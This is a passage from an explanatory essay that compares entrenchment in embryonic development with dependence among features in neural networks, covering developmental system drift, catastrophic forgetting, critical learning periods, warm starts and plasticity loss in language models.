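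The larva's feeding structures form early, but less depended on them than their timing suggests. The arms and gut mattered largely because they fed the developing adult, so once the egg carried enough yolk, little still depended on them. The changes to the micromeres are harder to explain this way, because micromere signals help to specify tissues that the adult also needs. The embryo seems to have kept many of these regulatory connections but changed when and where they operate.

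The network changed substantially within a few million years, although it had stayed similar in other sea urchins for far longer. Its earlier stability may have come partly from continued selection for a feeding larva, in which case the network could have changed sooner if that selection had ended.

### The same result by different means

Fly segmentation is one case of developmental system drift, a term John True and Eric Haag coined in 2001 for change in the genetic basis of a trait that is itself conserved. McColgan and DiFrisco (2024), in *Understanding developmental system drift*, distinguish it from genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of gene variants in a population. Both genetic drift and selection can contribute to developmental system drift.

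Roundworms provided some of the first examples. The vulva, the opening through which they lay eggs, forms in much the same way across many species. Yet *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* reports that *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus*, which diverged 250 million years ago, use different signalling systems to make it. McColgan and DiFrisco describe a similar result in vertebrates. The somites form in time with a set of genes whose activity rises and falls in cycles. Researchers found 40 to 100 such genes each in mouse, chicken and zebrafish, but only the counterparts of *Hes1* and *Hes5* were common to all three.

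System drift can happen because a network is robust, meaning some changes to its parts do not affect the outcome. Mutations that cause such changes can accumulate by chance. In simulations of plant growth, *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* let gene networks evolve for another 50,000 generations after fitness had levelled off. The regulatory mechanisms kept changing even though most populations gained almost no further fitness.

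It can also happen because the trait is not robust. When two traits share genes and selection changes one trait, the other is disturbed, and selection then favours mutations that restore it. The molars of mice and hamsters may be an example. The lower molar has kept its shape much better than the upper one, but *Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes* found that the timing of activity had diverged between the two species for 21.4% of genes in the lower molar, against 17.5% in the upper. The lower molar's development seems to have changed along with the upper molar's, while its final shape stayed much the same.

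Moving DNA between species shows that drift can create new dependencies, so a part from one species may not work in another even when both produce the same outcome. McColgan and DiFrisco describe an experiment on two tunicates, marine relatives of the vertebrates, that activate the same gene in the same nerve cell. The stretch of DNA that switches on the gene in *Ciona* also worked in *Molgula*, but the *Molgula* version failed in *Ciona*.

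A conserved trait is therefore poor evidence that the mechanism producing it is entrenched, because a trait can outlast comparable traits even when the genes that produce it don't outlast comparable genes.

### What allows deep parts to change

Redundancy lets evolution replace a part without an interval in which nothing does its job. If two mechanisms produce the same trait, one descendant lineage can lose the first and another can lose the second. McColgan and DiFrisco review a comparison of two *Caenorhabditis* species in which researchers reduced the activity of 1,333 matching genes and identified 91 whose roles had probably diverged. These 91 genes tended to belong to families with more functional overlap, and they included more transcription factors than core components of the cell.

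Duplication is one source of redundancy, and the second RNA from *odd-paired* shows that a single gene can achieve something similar. This depends on gene control being modular. A gene often has several enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch it on in particular tissues or at particular times. A mutation in one enhancer may affect only one of the gene's uses, while a mutation in the protein-coding part can affect all of them. So enhancers often vary more between species than the protein-coding parts of the genes they control, although some enhancers also have several uses.

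A part may also change because whatever depended on it has gone or no longer matters, as with the feeding structures of *H. erythrogramma*. Unlike in replacement, nothing has to take over the old function in detail. The extra yolk provided food without reproducing the arms or the gut.

Relaxed selection gives a poorly integrated change time to improve. This fits the earlier simulations, in which major parts were most likely to change under good conditions. Wimsatt and Schank use Darwin's finches as an example. A difference of a few percent in beak depth can determine which birds survive a bad year, but may not matter when food is plentiful. The evidence from flies and the sea urchin doesn't show that a deep change survived in this way.

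Biologists have mostly identified these conditions after finding a deep change. A better test would be to measure redundancy and modularity in several lineages first, then check whether they predict where early development has changed most. Amphibians would be a good place to start, because Wimsatt and Schank note that changes in early development are relatively common in amphibians but do not know whether those changes share a cause.

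## How dependence works under gradient descent

A new gene could take control of head development in the fly because an older mechanism still worked while the new one was incomplete. Gradient descent may not need such an overlap, because it computes how each weight affects the error and can adjust a feature and its dependents together. A network with only eleven weights is enough to show how much of Wimsatt's argument still applies when training replaces mutation.

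### Ten readers of one feature

A reader is a later part of a network that takes a given feature as its input. Suppose a network receives a number x and multiplies it by a shared weight w, and ten readers use the result. Each reader multiplies it again by its own weight v<sub>i</sub>, so output i is v<sub>i</sub>·w·x. All eleven weights are 1, every output should equal x, and the network makes no errors. The average of x² is 1. Training reduces the loss, which here is half the sum of the squared errors, averaged over the inputs:

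L = ½ Σ (v<sub>i</sub>w − t<sub>i</sub>)²

The target t<sub>i</sub> is the number by which output i should multiply x, and it starts at 1 for all ten outputs.

If you halve w and change nothing else, every output is off by 0.5, and the loss rises from 0 to 10 × ½ × 0.5² = 1.25. With only one output, it would rise to 0.125. So far Wimsatt's argument holds, because the loss from damaging the shared weight grows in proportion to the number of outputs that depend on it.

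But if you double w and halve all ten reader weights, the outputs stay the same and the loss stays at 0, because the feature's dependents changed with it. A mutation would have to make eleven coordinated changes to do this. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, point out that the same kind of rescaling works in many larger networks, where you can multiply one layer by any positive number and divide another by it.

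### What training does to the shared weight

Gradient flow is an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If e<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub>w − t<sub>i</sub> is the error of output i, the weights change at these rates:

dw/dt = −Σ e<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>

dv<sub>i</sub>/dt = −e<sub>i</sub>w

Multiplying the first equation by 2w gives the rate at which w² changes. Multiplying the second by 2v<sub>i</sub> and summing over the readers gives the rate at which Σv² changes. Both rates equal −2w Σ e<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>, so the difference w² − Σv² stays at its initial value, which here is 1 − 10 = −9.

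Now suppose output 1 must reverse its sign, so t<sub>1</sub> becomes −1, while training continues on the other nine as before. When the error reaches zero, v<sub>1</sub> must be −1/w and the other reader weights 1/w, which makes Σv² equal to 10/w². The conserved difference then gives

w² − 10/w² = −9, or (w² − 1)(w² + 10) = 0

so w ends at 1 or −1. To reach −1 it would have to pass through 0, where all the outputs vanish and the loss is 5. But the loss starts at 2, and gradient flow can only lower it, so w stays positive and ends at 1. Along the way it dips to about 0.87, and the nine other readers make up for this by rising about 5%. They end where they began, and only v<sub>1</sub> has reversed.

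If all ten outputs must reverse, the ten readers change in step and share one value v. The conserved difference becomes w² − 10v² = −9, so v² can never fall below 0.9. The readers therefore can't cross zero, and the shared weight has to change sign instead. It ends at −1, with every reader back at 1. At the start, w moves ten times as fast as any reader because ten errors all push it the same way. Having many dependents means that a harmful change to w raises the loss more, but it also speeds up a change that reduces every output's error.

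Finally, suppose output 1 must reverse and the training data no longer include the other nine outputs. Their reader weights stay at 1, because no error acts on them. The conserved difference reduces to w² − v<sub>1</sub>² = 0, so w and v<sub>1</sub> shrink together towards 0, and output 1 stalls there without reversing. Each of the other nine outputs equals w·x, so they also fall towards 0 as a side effect of training output 1.

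| What the training includes | Shared weight at the end | Readers at the end | Other nine outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 reverses, nine stay the same | 1 | v<sub>1</sub> is −1, the rest are 1 | unchanged |
| All ten reverse | −1 | all are 1 | reversed, as required |
| Output 1 reverses, nine are left out | approaches 0 | v<sub>1</sub> approaches 0, the rest are 1 | lost |

The stall in the last row depends on an exact tie between w and v<sub>1</sub>. If w starts slightly smaller, it eventually crosses zero and the nine outputs reverse. If v<sub>1</sub> starts slightly smaller, it crosses zero instead, and w climbs back to about 1 and restores the nine outputs. Near a tie, whether the untrained outputs survive depends on which of the two values starts smaller, regardless of how many untrained outputs there are.

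In every row, ten parts of the network depend on the shared weight, but they protect it only when training still includes outputs that depend on its current value. Selection always tests an animal's organs, since an embryo that fails to form a heart dies whatever else selection currently favours, but a network's training data can leave out most of what the network does.

The results in this example would be the same whether w had formed before its readers, after them or at the same time, because the equations contain only the current weights and targets. The nine trained readers even help output 1 to change by keeping w away from zero, and without them the reversal stalls.

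### Selection as noisy gradient descent

Blind mutation and informed training are more alike than they look. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a network that learns by mutation alone. Each mutation adds a small random number to every weight. The training rule always keeps a mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps one that does with probability e<sup>−βΔL</sup>, where ΔL is the rise in loss and β sets how strict the rule is. They proved that for very small mutations, the weights follow gradient descent with added random noise. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

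Averaged over many runs, selection on tiny mutations would thus change the shared weight and the parts of the network that use it along the same paths as training. The proof covers a single network with a simple acceptance rule, not populations or mutations that rewire the network. The equivalence is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, though simulations with larger ones showed much the same behaviour.

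Biological mutation and training differ mainly in the size and scope of the changes they make. Shifting w alone by an amount δ raises the loss by 5δ², which is 1.25 when δ is 0.5 but only 0.0005 when δ is 0.01. Biological mutations often have no small version. In Kauffman's circuits a mutation detached a whole connection, and in Hsp90 it replaced one amino acid with another. Mutations also rarely alter a part and its dependents together. Entrenchment should be weakest in training, which changes all the weights at once in small steps.

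### Catastrophic forgetting

The last row of the table shows catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses what it knew when it learns something new. Researchers knew about this long before anyone connected it with entrenchment. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who taught a network the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. They then trained it only on the sums that involve adding two. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

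French traces the problem to the single set of weights that all the sums share, which also allows such networks to generalize. Once the old sums were no longer in the training data, errors on them stopped affecting the weights, so sharing weights with the new sums did not protect the old ones.

If this explanation is right, forgetting should largely disappear when the old tasks stay in the loss. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on four tasks in turn: adding, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. It forgot nothing when they had it generate examples of the earlier tasks and mixed these into the training, a method known as replay. Replay worked almost as well when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct,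 a model with about a billion weights, to write code for designing computer chips.

Replay can't fully protect earlier learning when a network has almost no spare capacity. The ten-reader network doesn't show this limit because each output has its own reader, so the network can always satisfy every target. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with six million weights on a mixture of English and Spanish, using 17,000 words or word pieces per weight, which left it almost no spare capacity. After that, the model lost some of its English ability whenever its Spanish improved, even with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. A similar model with much less pretraining improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

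A network may also stop producing something without losing the feature behind it. In early experiments that French reviews, networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting went deeper. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, followed both kinds of loss in small models trained on an artificial grammar. In one version, the grammar allowed six ways to expand each symbol, and fine-tuning used only three of them. The models soon stopped producing the other three but could still interpret them in a text and use them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

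The two losses also responded differently to the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the models took about ten times as long to stop producing the deleted forms, but about a hundred times as long to lose the representations. When a weight is pushed steadily in one direction, the distance it moves is proportional to the number of steps, so steps a tenth the size take ten times as many to cover the same distance. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of their number, and smaller steps take a hundred times as many. The behaviour therefore seems to change because of the error signal, and the representations because noise builds up in the weights. In support of this, Luo and colleagues showed that pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could preserve the representations.

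They found a similar delay in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its French output dropped sharply well before the hundredth step. When they put French back into the training data early, the model recovered at once, but it relearned French much less well if they waited until the representations had begun to decay. Results were similar for English and Turkish. In larger models that write computer code, the delay appeared only in limited cases.

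In the ten-reader network, the shared weight fell as fast as the output during training. The new training data no longer required the old representations in Luo and colleagues' models, but they persisted for a long time because the average update barely changed them. A feature with no active dependents can therefore survive a short period of fine-tuning, so survival alone doesn't show that a feature is entrenched.

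Further training can also damage the readers. In a language model, each word or word piece has its own final set of weights, which turn the network's internal state into a score for that word. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of several models during further training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the final weights of words that were rare in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable. Unused readers can change in a language model, although they couldn't in the toy network, probably because raising the probability of some words lowers that of the rest.

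Forgetting also depends on the type of training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that models forget less under reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model generates, than when they learn to imitate fixed examples. The size of the change in a model's outputs on the new task strongly predicted how much it forgot. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined one model with three billion weights and found that imitation damaged more of its circuits, connected parts that together carry out a computation, than reinforcement learning did. The model also learned the new task faster by imitation, so some of the difference may come from how much each method changed the model.

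### What eleven weights leave out

Du and colleagues proved that the conservation law holds well beyond this example, for every unit in networks whose units pass on either the whole signal or only its positive part, if the training steps are infinitely small. With ordinary steps, it holds approximately at best. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the law also fails for units whose output does not scale in proportion to their input, and derives a formula for the discrepancy.

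The training method can also change the outcome. Many language models learn with Adam, a form of gradient descent. Luo and colleagues explain that Adam makes each weight's step about the same size, however large its gradient is. If all ten outputs had to reverse under Adam, w would lose the tenfold speed advantage that let it reverse while the readers stayed positive.

A linear network also makes compensation look too easy. If w became negative, the readers could restore the old outputs by changing sign. In a network whose units block negative signals, a feature with w = −1 would respond only to negative values of x, and no change to the readers could recover what the network used to compute from positive values of x. The readers in the example are also the last step before the output, and a longer chain of features might be harder to adjust together. With so few fixed parts, the example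 cannot show loss of plasticity.

### Early layers and early training

Networks process their input in layers, each of which takes the results of the layer below. Wimsatt and Schank would count the first layer as the most entrenched because every other layer is downstream of it. The most entrenched step in an embryo also happens first, but training adjusts all of a network's layers from the beginning, so a feature in the first layer may form later than one near the output.

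Lower layers often settle first. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) recounts evidence for this and notes that it contradicts an older belief that lower layers learn more slowly because the error signal fades before it reaches them. According to *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), it isn't clear whether the lower layers stop changing because they have found good weights or because the error signal no longer reaches them.

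Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested how much networks relied on each layer. They saved each network's random starting weights, trained the network to classify images, and then reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. In a simple network that recognized handwritten digits, resetting the first layer greatly harmed performance, while resetting any higher layer made little difference. Deeper networks of a similar design were also most sensitive to resetting their lower layers, as the count predicts.

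In residual networks, which have extra connections that carry a signal around a block of layers, the sensitive layers were instead spread throughout the network. In a residual network with 152 layers, resetting a typical block raised the error rate from 8.54% to only 8.74%. The extra connections probably act as the back-up routes that lower entrenchment in Wimsatt and Schank's account. Resetting all the individually dispensable layers at once did much more damage, so some of them may have been backing each other up.

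Zhang and colleagues also replaced a layer's weights with new random numbers instead of its starting ones. In the digit network, replacing any layer this way reduced accuracy to chance. The starting numbers were just as random, but the rest of the network had adapted to them during training. Later parts of a network can therefore come to depend on accidents of the starting weights, as well as on what the network has learned.

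In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) reset smaller parts of a residual network and again found that only a few mattered a great deal. The pattern was similar with other starting weights and another training method. How far a part's weights had moved during training did not predict how much that part mattered.

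Language models also tolerate the loss of many layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy in predicting text. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that skipping a few middle layers did limited harm, but replacing the middle layers with copies of a single one was catastrophic, which suggests that the layers don't all do the same thing.

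*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports the effects of removing individual layers from SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers. Removing the twelfth layer did the most damage, increasing perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 63,000%. Removing the second layer increased it by about 2,700%, and removing the fourth by only 13%. A layer's position is therefore a poor guide to how much depends on it, at least in this model. These experiments don't compare features by when they formed, so they provide little evidence about whether older features are harder to change.

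### Why broad distinctions come first

A network may learn one feature before another simply because the first is more useful. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order exactly for a linear network with two sets of weights. The network learned the properties of living things, for example that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. On such data, it first distinguishes animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species.

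They broke the data down into independent distinctions and gave each a strength s, which is larger when the distinction accounts for more of the properties. Starting from very small weights, the network learns a distinction in a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Here τ is a constant set by the learning rate and the amount of data, and ε is the small initial strength of the distinction in the network. With ε = 0.001, a distinction of strength 4 takes about 2.1τ to learn, and one of strength 1 takes about 6.9τ. The learned strength of each stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. A network with only one set of weights takes τ ln(s/ε) to learn a distinction of strength s, which gives 8.3τ for strength 4 and 6.9τ for strength 1, so it learns both at nearly the same time and without sudden jumps.

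The deep network therefore learns in stages, as children seem to, and makes temporary mistakes. For a while it tends to predict that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet how fish differ from birds.

In this theory, the later distinctions do not build on the earlier ones. The formula for each distinction contains only its own strength, so the network would learn to separate birds from fish just as early even if it never separated animals from plants. Erasing the broad distinction would still raise the loss the most, even though no other distinction depends on it. Erasing a distinction of strength s raises the loss by ½s², which is 8 for a strength of 4 and 0.5 for a strength of 1.

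This makes it hard to infer entrenchment from the order in which larger models learn. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found that language models acquire abstract linguistic categories in distinct stages, before more specific patterns. This order fits theories in which complex structures need simpler ones first, but the study does not establish how much of the order is due to the frequency of each pattern in the training text. Blocking an abstract category during training would help separate the two explanations. If the specific patterns depend on the category, they should appear late or not at all, whereas under Saxe's theory they would appear at the usual time.

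## Damage early in training that later training does not repair

Another way to test whether later learning depends on early learning is to disrupt a network's early training and then give it everything it needs to recover. In animals, some early damage lasts for life. A child whose cataract is removed too late may never see well through that eye. Biologists call the time when a temporary deficit can do permanent harm a critical period.

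### Blurred pictures first

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a cataract in a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The photographs, from the standard CIFAR-10 collection, measure 32 by 32 pixels. For the first stretch of training, the researchers shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained a control network on sharp pictures alone for 160 epochs.

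If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than the control, making up to three times as many errors. A blur that lasted only 40 epochs did the most harm if it began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. It had little or no effect if it began much later.

Networks that began with upside-down pictures or shuffled class labels soon caught up, with no lasting harm. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred ones that pictures contain no fine detail.

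Entrenchment would predict roughly this pattern. Shuffled labels mainly affect the last layer, which no other layer depends on, while blur affects the simple features that later layers use. When the blur ended too late, the first layer never developed filters for fine detail. But blurring and shuffling are different kinds of damage, so the contrast can't show that the number of dependent layers made the difference.

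### The kittens

The experiment was inspired by work on kittens that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel began publishing in 1963. They covered one eye early in a kitten's life, and the kitten permanently lost vision in that eye. In 1980, Carl Olson and Ralph Freeman covered one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages, and the effect rose and fell with age much as it did in the networks. Adult humans can adapt to seeing the world upside down, which parallels the harmless deficits. Animals raised in the dark have a longer critical period and suffer less severe effects, which resembles the result with noise.

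Neuroscientists usually explain critical periods by chemical changes that make the brain less plastic with age. Artificial networks have critical periods without this chemistry, so it cannot be necessary for all of them. The comparison with animals is loose, however, because Achille and colleagues blurred all of the network's input but compared it with kittens that had one eye covered. They did so because there was too little data on cataracts. Early blur may even be useful in people. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis that newborns' poor eyesight helps the brain learn to combine information across large areas of the visual field.

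### Information in the weights

To see what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues estimated how strongly the outputs depended on the weights. They used the Fisher information, which you can calculate from the gradient of the network's predictions:

tr(F) = average of ‖∇<sub>w</sub> log p<sub>w</sub>(y|x)‖²

Here x is a training picture, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and p<sub>w</sub>(y|x) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to that label. A high value means that small changes to the weights would alter the predictions a lot.

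In normal training, the value rose steeply at first and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slightly. Networks were most sensitive to blur at about the time the value peaked. Normally the middle layers held most of the information, but after 100 epochs of blur the top layers held more, and training on sharp pictures did not reverse this. When the blur ended earlier, some of the information moved back to the middle layers.

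The later fall is weak evidence against an explanation based on entrenchment. If more of the network came to depend on the early features, changing the weights should disturb the outputs more as training continued, but it disturbed them less. The evidence is weak because the measure sums over all the weights, so it could fall even while more of the network came to depend on a few features.

### How little the effect requires

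Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in a much simpler system. Their network had two pathways, like two eyes, and added their outputs. Because the network was linear, no unit could get stuck at zero output. The learning rate also stayed constant.

When the researchers blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature and the blocked one never caught up. Starting the block at epoch 400 affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and starting it at epoch 750 made almost no difference. They also reproduced in the network a 1972 experiment by R. W. Guillery, who covered one of an animal's eyes and damaged a small part of the retina in the other. The covered eye later learned to see only in the region where the other eye was damaged. The blocked pathway likewise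 learned only the feature that the researchers had disabled in the other pathway.

The effect occurs because both pathways learn from the same error. Suppose the network has to learn one feature of strength 10, with pathway A supplying a and pathway B supplying b. If each pathway has D layers of equal strength, a grows at the rate

da/dt = D · a<sup>2−2/D</sup> · (10 − a − b)

and b follows the same rule with a and b exchanged. Start both at 0.01, block B until a reaches 1, then let both learn until the error is zero.

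| Layers in each pathway | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

With one layer, both pathways grow at the same speed once B is free, so B ends up nearly as strong as A. With more layers, a stronger pathway grows faster, so A removes the error before B has learned much. Kleinman and colleagues found the same effect of depth in networks with 2 to 13 layers per pathway.

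Nothing in this network builds on the feature that A learned. B stays weak because A has left no error for B to learn from. This is a third possible cause of lasting damage, besides dependence and loss of plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also distinguishes this cause from a general loss of the ability to train.

The two-pathway network still gives the right output, so Kleinman and colleagues used another problem to study lasting errors. They trained linear networks to fill in a 100-by-100 table of numbers from 2,000 known entries, first with a table composed of ten underlying patterns, then with one composed of five. After long training on the first table, networks with two or three layers filled in the second less accurately, even after 30,000 more epochs. Networks with one layer were unaffected, but they filled in the missing entries poorly either way.

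The harm disappeared when the network had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries. With fewer entries, many tables fit the known ones, so the network can keep remnants of the first table without making errors in training. Better data can therefore repair some damage that more training on the same data would not.

### Warm starts

Early training on good data can also do lasting damage. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a picture collection and then on the whole collection. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the whole collection from random weights. Both kinds fitted the training pictures equally well, but the warm-started ones were usually less accurate on new pictures.

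| Picture collection | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |

These figures are for an 18-layer residual network trained with Adam. Even a few epochs of training on half the CIFAR-10 images harmed the network.

Ash and Adams found a remedy they call "shrink and perturb". Before adding new data, they multiplied every weight by a number below 1, such as 0.6, and added a little random noise. Shrinking the weights of a simple network doesn't change which class it predicts but makes it less confident, so the old pictures produce errors again. The treated networks were as accurate as those trained from random weights, and they trained faster.

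The success of this remedy makes it unlikely that later layers' dependence on early features explains the harm from warm starts. Shrinking all the weights together keeps the early features and the later layers that use them in much the same proportions. If those later layers had prevented improvement before the shrinking, they should still have prevented it afterwards.

A larger learning rate can also repair much of the damage from blur. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a residual network and reset the learning rate to its starting value when the sharp pictures arrived. This removed nearly all of the accuracy gap caused by blur and all of the gap caused by warm starts.

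Achille and colleagues had argued that a falling learning rate could not explain critical periods, because they also found one with a constant rate. But their constant rate was only 0.001. Their usual rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% per epoch, so it would have taken about 130 epochs to fall that low. The constant-rate network had therefore taken small steps from the beginning, and Pawlak found that recovery was better with larger steps.

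Larger steps may work by erasing what the network learned first. When Ash and Adams found settings that made warm-started networks as accurate as fresh ones, training took about as long as starting again, and the final weights had little in common with the warm start. So the damage from blur is not permanent in principle, but repairing it may take nearly as long as retraining.

### When networks stop learning

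Changing the data once rarely shows how much a network's general ability to learn has declined. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

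Many units had become inactive in their other experiments, and units had become more alike. To counter this, Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which occasionally gives a unit new random incoming weights. It chooses the unit with the lowest utility, a running average of

|output of the unit| × Σ |weights from the unit to the next layer|

This is close to a weighted version of Wimsatt's count, but it covers only the next layer. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 training steps. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn for as long as the researchers tested them.

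The method left the most heavily used units alone, so those units could not have caused the networks' failure to learn. Loss of plasticity therefore seems to be a separate problem from entrenchment. Dohare and colleagues tested whether networks could learn new tasks, not whether they could revise old features, so the result does not show that the heavily used units would have been easy to change.

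### Longer pretraining

Language models can also become harder to fine-tune with more pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or word pieces) did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on a set of science questions, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. They found no such decline in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

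The researchers then pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise damaged the model's predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

So changing the weights did more damage later in training, as entrenchment predicts, but Springer and colleagues could explain this without any dependence between features. They analysed the kind of linear network that Saxe and colleagues studied, in which each feature develops independently. Each new feature improves the network but also adds something that noise in the weights can damage. With noise of size γ and d inputs, learning another feature makes the disturbed network worse if the feature's strength is below 2dγ². Because the network learns strong features first, it eventually reaches features below this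 threshold.

Adding noise to the weights measures nearly the same property as the Fisher information, yet Springer's models became more sensitive to changes in their weights during training, while the image networks became less sensitive after an early peak. The networks and data were very different, so we can't assume that either trend holds for networks in general.

A fragile model may still be able to learn. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested this ability directly. They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Earlier training helped most models learn Vietnamese at first, but all of them eventually got worse at it. The number of language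 blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × P<sup>0.83</sup>

where P is the number of weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, not far from where OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they tested had 314 million.

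The three smallest models also declined when the languages were mixed throughout, so the decline does not require sudden changes in the data. No internal measurement, including the size of the weights and the share of inactive units, tracked the decline in every model.

Some remedies act during pretraining. One is weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from fine-tuning. Some models that performed worse than others after pretraining performed better than them after fine-tuning. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks lose less plasticity when the data change gradually.

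### Second languages

People generally find a second language harder to learn the later they start, but this doesn't seem to be true of language models. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on one language and then another did as well as or better than models trained on both together. For *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), Koga, Kando and Miyao trained models on recordings of speech to children and tested how well the models told speech sounds apart. Models that started the second language later tended to tell its sounds apart better.

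These results do not rule out critical periods in language models. A first language probably provides many features that a second can use, whereas blurred pictures lack information that the network will need later. A closer equivalent of the blur experiment would be to train a model on text with the words in each sentence shuffled, then on normal text.

### Separating stiffness from dependence

In most of these experiments, the length of training and the amount built on early features increase together. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train networks for the same length of time and vary only how much depends on one early feature.

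Researchers could first teach the same feature to two groups of networks. One group would then learn many tasks that use the feature, while the other would spend the same number of steps learning equally difficult tasks that do not use it. Finally, the researchers would train both groups to change the feature, and separately teach copies of both groups something unrelated.

| Final task | If dependence is the cause | If loss of plasticity is the cause |
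|---|---|---|
| Change the feature, many dependents | slow | slow |
| Change the feature, few dependents | fast | slow |
| Learn something unrelated | fast | slow |

The researchers would need to remove the feature from some copies to confirm that the later tasks depend on it. They would also need to keep those tasks in the training data during the change, because the readers in the ten-reader network protected the shared weight only while training included them. Finally, the old version of the feature must cause errors on the new data, because otherwise it could persist just because there was no error to correct.

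None of the studies described here made this comparison, though someone may have done so elsewhere. The closest they came was varying depth. Achille and colleagues found that blur did more lasting damage in deeper networks, which have more layers downstream of the first. But greater depth also made early damage worse in the two-pathway linear network, where no other feature depended on the one the pathways competed to learn.

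## Circuits built on earlier circuits in language models

A layer's depth is only a rough guide to how much other layers depend on it, because a later layer may make little use of an earlier one. In some transformers, the type of network behind most language models, researchers have identified pairs of learned mechanisms and shown that one fails without the other. The best-studied pair lets a model continue a pattern it has seen only once.

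### How a model continues a repeated pattern

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, here called a record, for each token in a text. Each layer reads the records and adds to them. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one record to another. For each token, a head gives weights to other tokens and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights.

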